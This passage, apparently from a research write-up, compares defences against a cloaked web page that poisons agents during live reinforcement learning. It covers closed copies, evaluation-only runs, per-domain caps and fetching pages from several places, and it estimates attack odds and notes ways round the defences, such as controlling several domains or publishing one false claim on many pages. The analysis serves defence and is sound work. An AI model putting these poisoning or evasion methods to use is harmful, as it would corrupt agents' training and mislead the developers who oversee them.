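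With *closed training and a short live phase*, the shop gets fewer visits. If only a tenth of OpenWebRL's rollouts were live, a site with ten tasks would receive about 25 rollouts instead of 245. An agent that starts a trial on 1% of visits would then have a 22% chance of starting at least one, down from 91%. Fewer visits help little with an action the agent already takes often. The live pages also come last, so no later training can correct what the agent learns from them. When Ishmam and Marino trained agents on the newest version of their sites and then on the oldest, the agents got worse at the newest, so a short last phase can undo earlier learning. Putting the live phase first isn't clearly safer, because later clean training did not remove the backdoors that Boisvert and colleagues studied.

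*Live evaluation only* gives the strongest protection of the six, because the agent's weights don't change while it visits the shop. The trial page can lower or raise the agent's test score, which might affect which version of the model the developer releases, but the agent can't learn from it to start trials. This holds only as long as nobody adds the evaluation rollouts to later training data. Live evaluation doesn't protect the websites from the agent, however. Anthropic's incidents happened during evaluations and internal use, so live evaluation needs its own limits on what the agent may do.

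A *cap on each domain's share of updates* works even if the trainer never discovers the cloaking. By the earlier estimate, a shop that supplies 0.73% of the rollouts that affect the model can spread a habit that lowers the agent's success rate elsewhere by up to about 0.7 percentage points. A cap of 0.1% would reduce this to about 0.1 points. The trainer has to measure each domain's share after discarding groups with equal rewards, because that step raises a hostile page's share. A cap slows a habit that doesn't lower success elsewhere, but can't stop it. It also fails to limit an attacker who controls several domains or a script that runs on many.

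The cap should probably limit the number of rollouts from each site as well as their share, because unrelated clean tasks hardly weakened the backdoor that Guo and colleagues planted. Strict caps can also discard many tasks. Twenty sites supply about half of WebGym's tasks. If they contribute equally and no other site exceeds the cap, limiting each site to 1% of the tasks that remain would remove 37.5% of the collection.

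*Fetching a page from several places* means loading it through different networks and browsers and comparing the results. This is the only arrangement aimed directly at cloaking. It exposes the furniture shop only if at least one visit looks like a real customer's and reaches the sorting menu, which is unlikely when the same kind of program does all the clicking. For image datasets, Carlini and colleagues suggest a related check, in which a caption is trusted only if many websites use it for the same picture. Such a check can't confirm a shop's prices and stock, because no other website has that information, and an attacker can get around it for general facts by publishing the same false claim on several pages.

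Comparing pages is easier when the trainer makes closed copies, because each site needs checking only once instead of at every rollout. For a few important sites, a person could also record the pages by hand, using an ordinary browser on a home connection. The furniture shop would then serve its normal page, and the copy would contain a sorting menu that works. This wouldn't help against a shop that shows the trial page to everyone, but such a shop would annoy its customers, and the person making the recording would see the problem.
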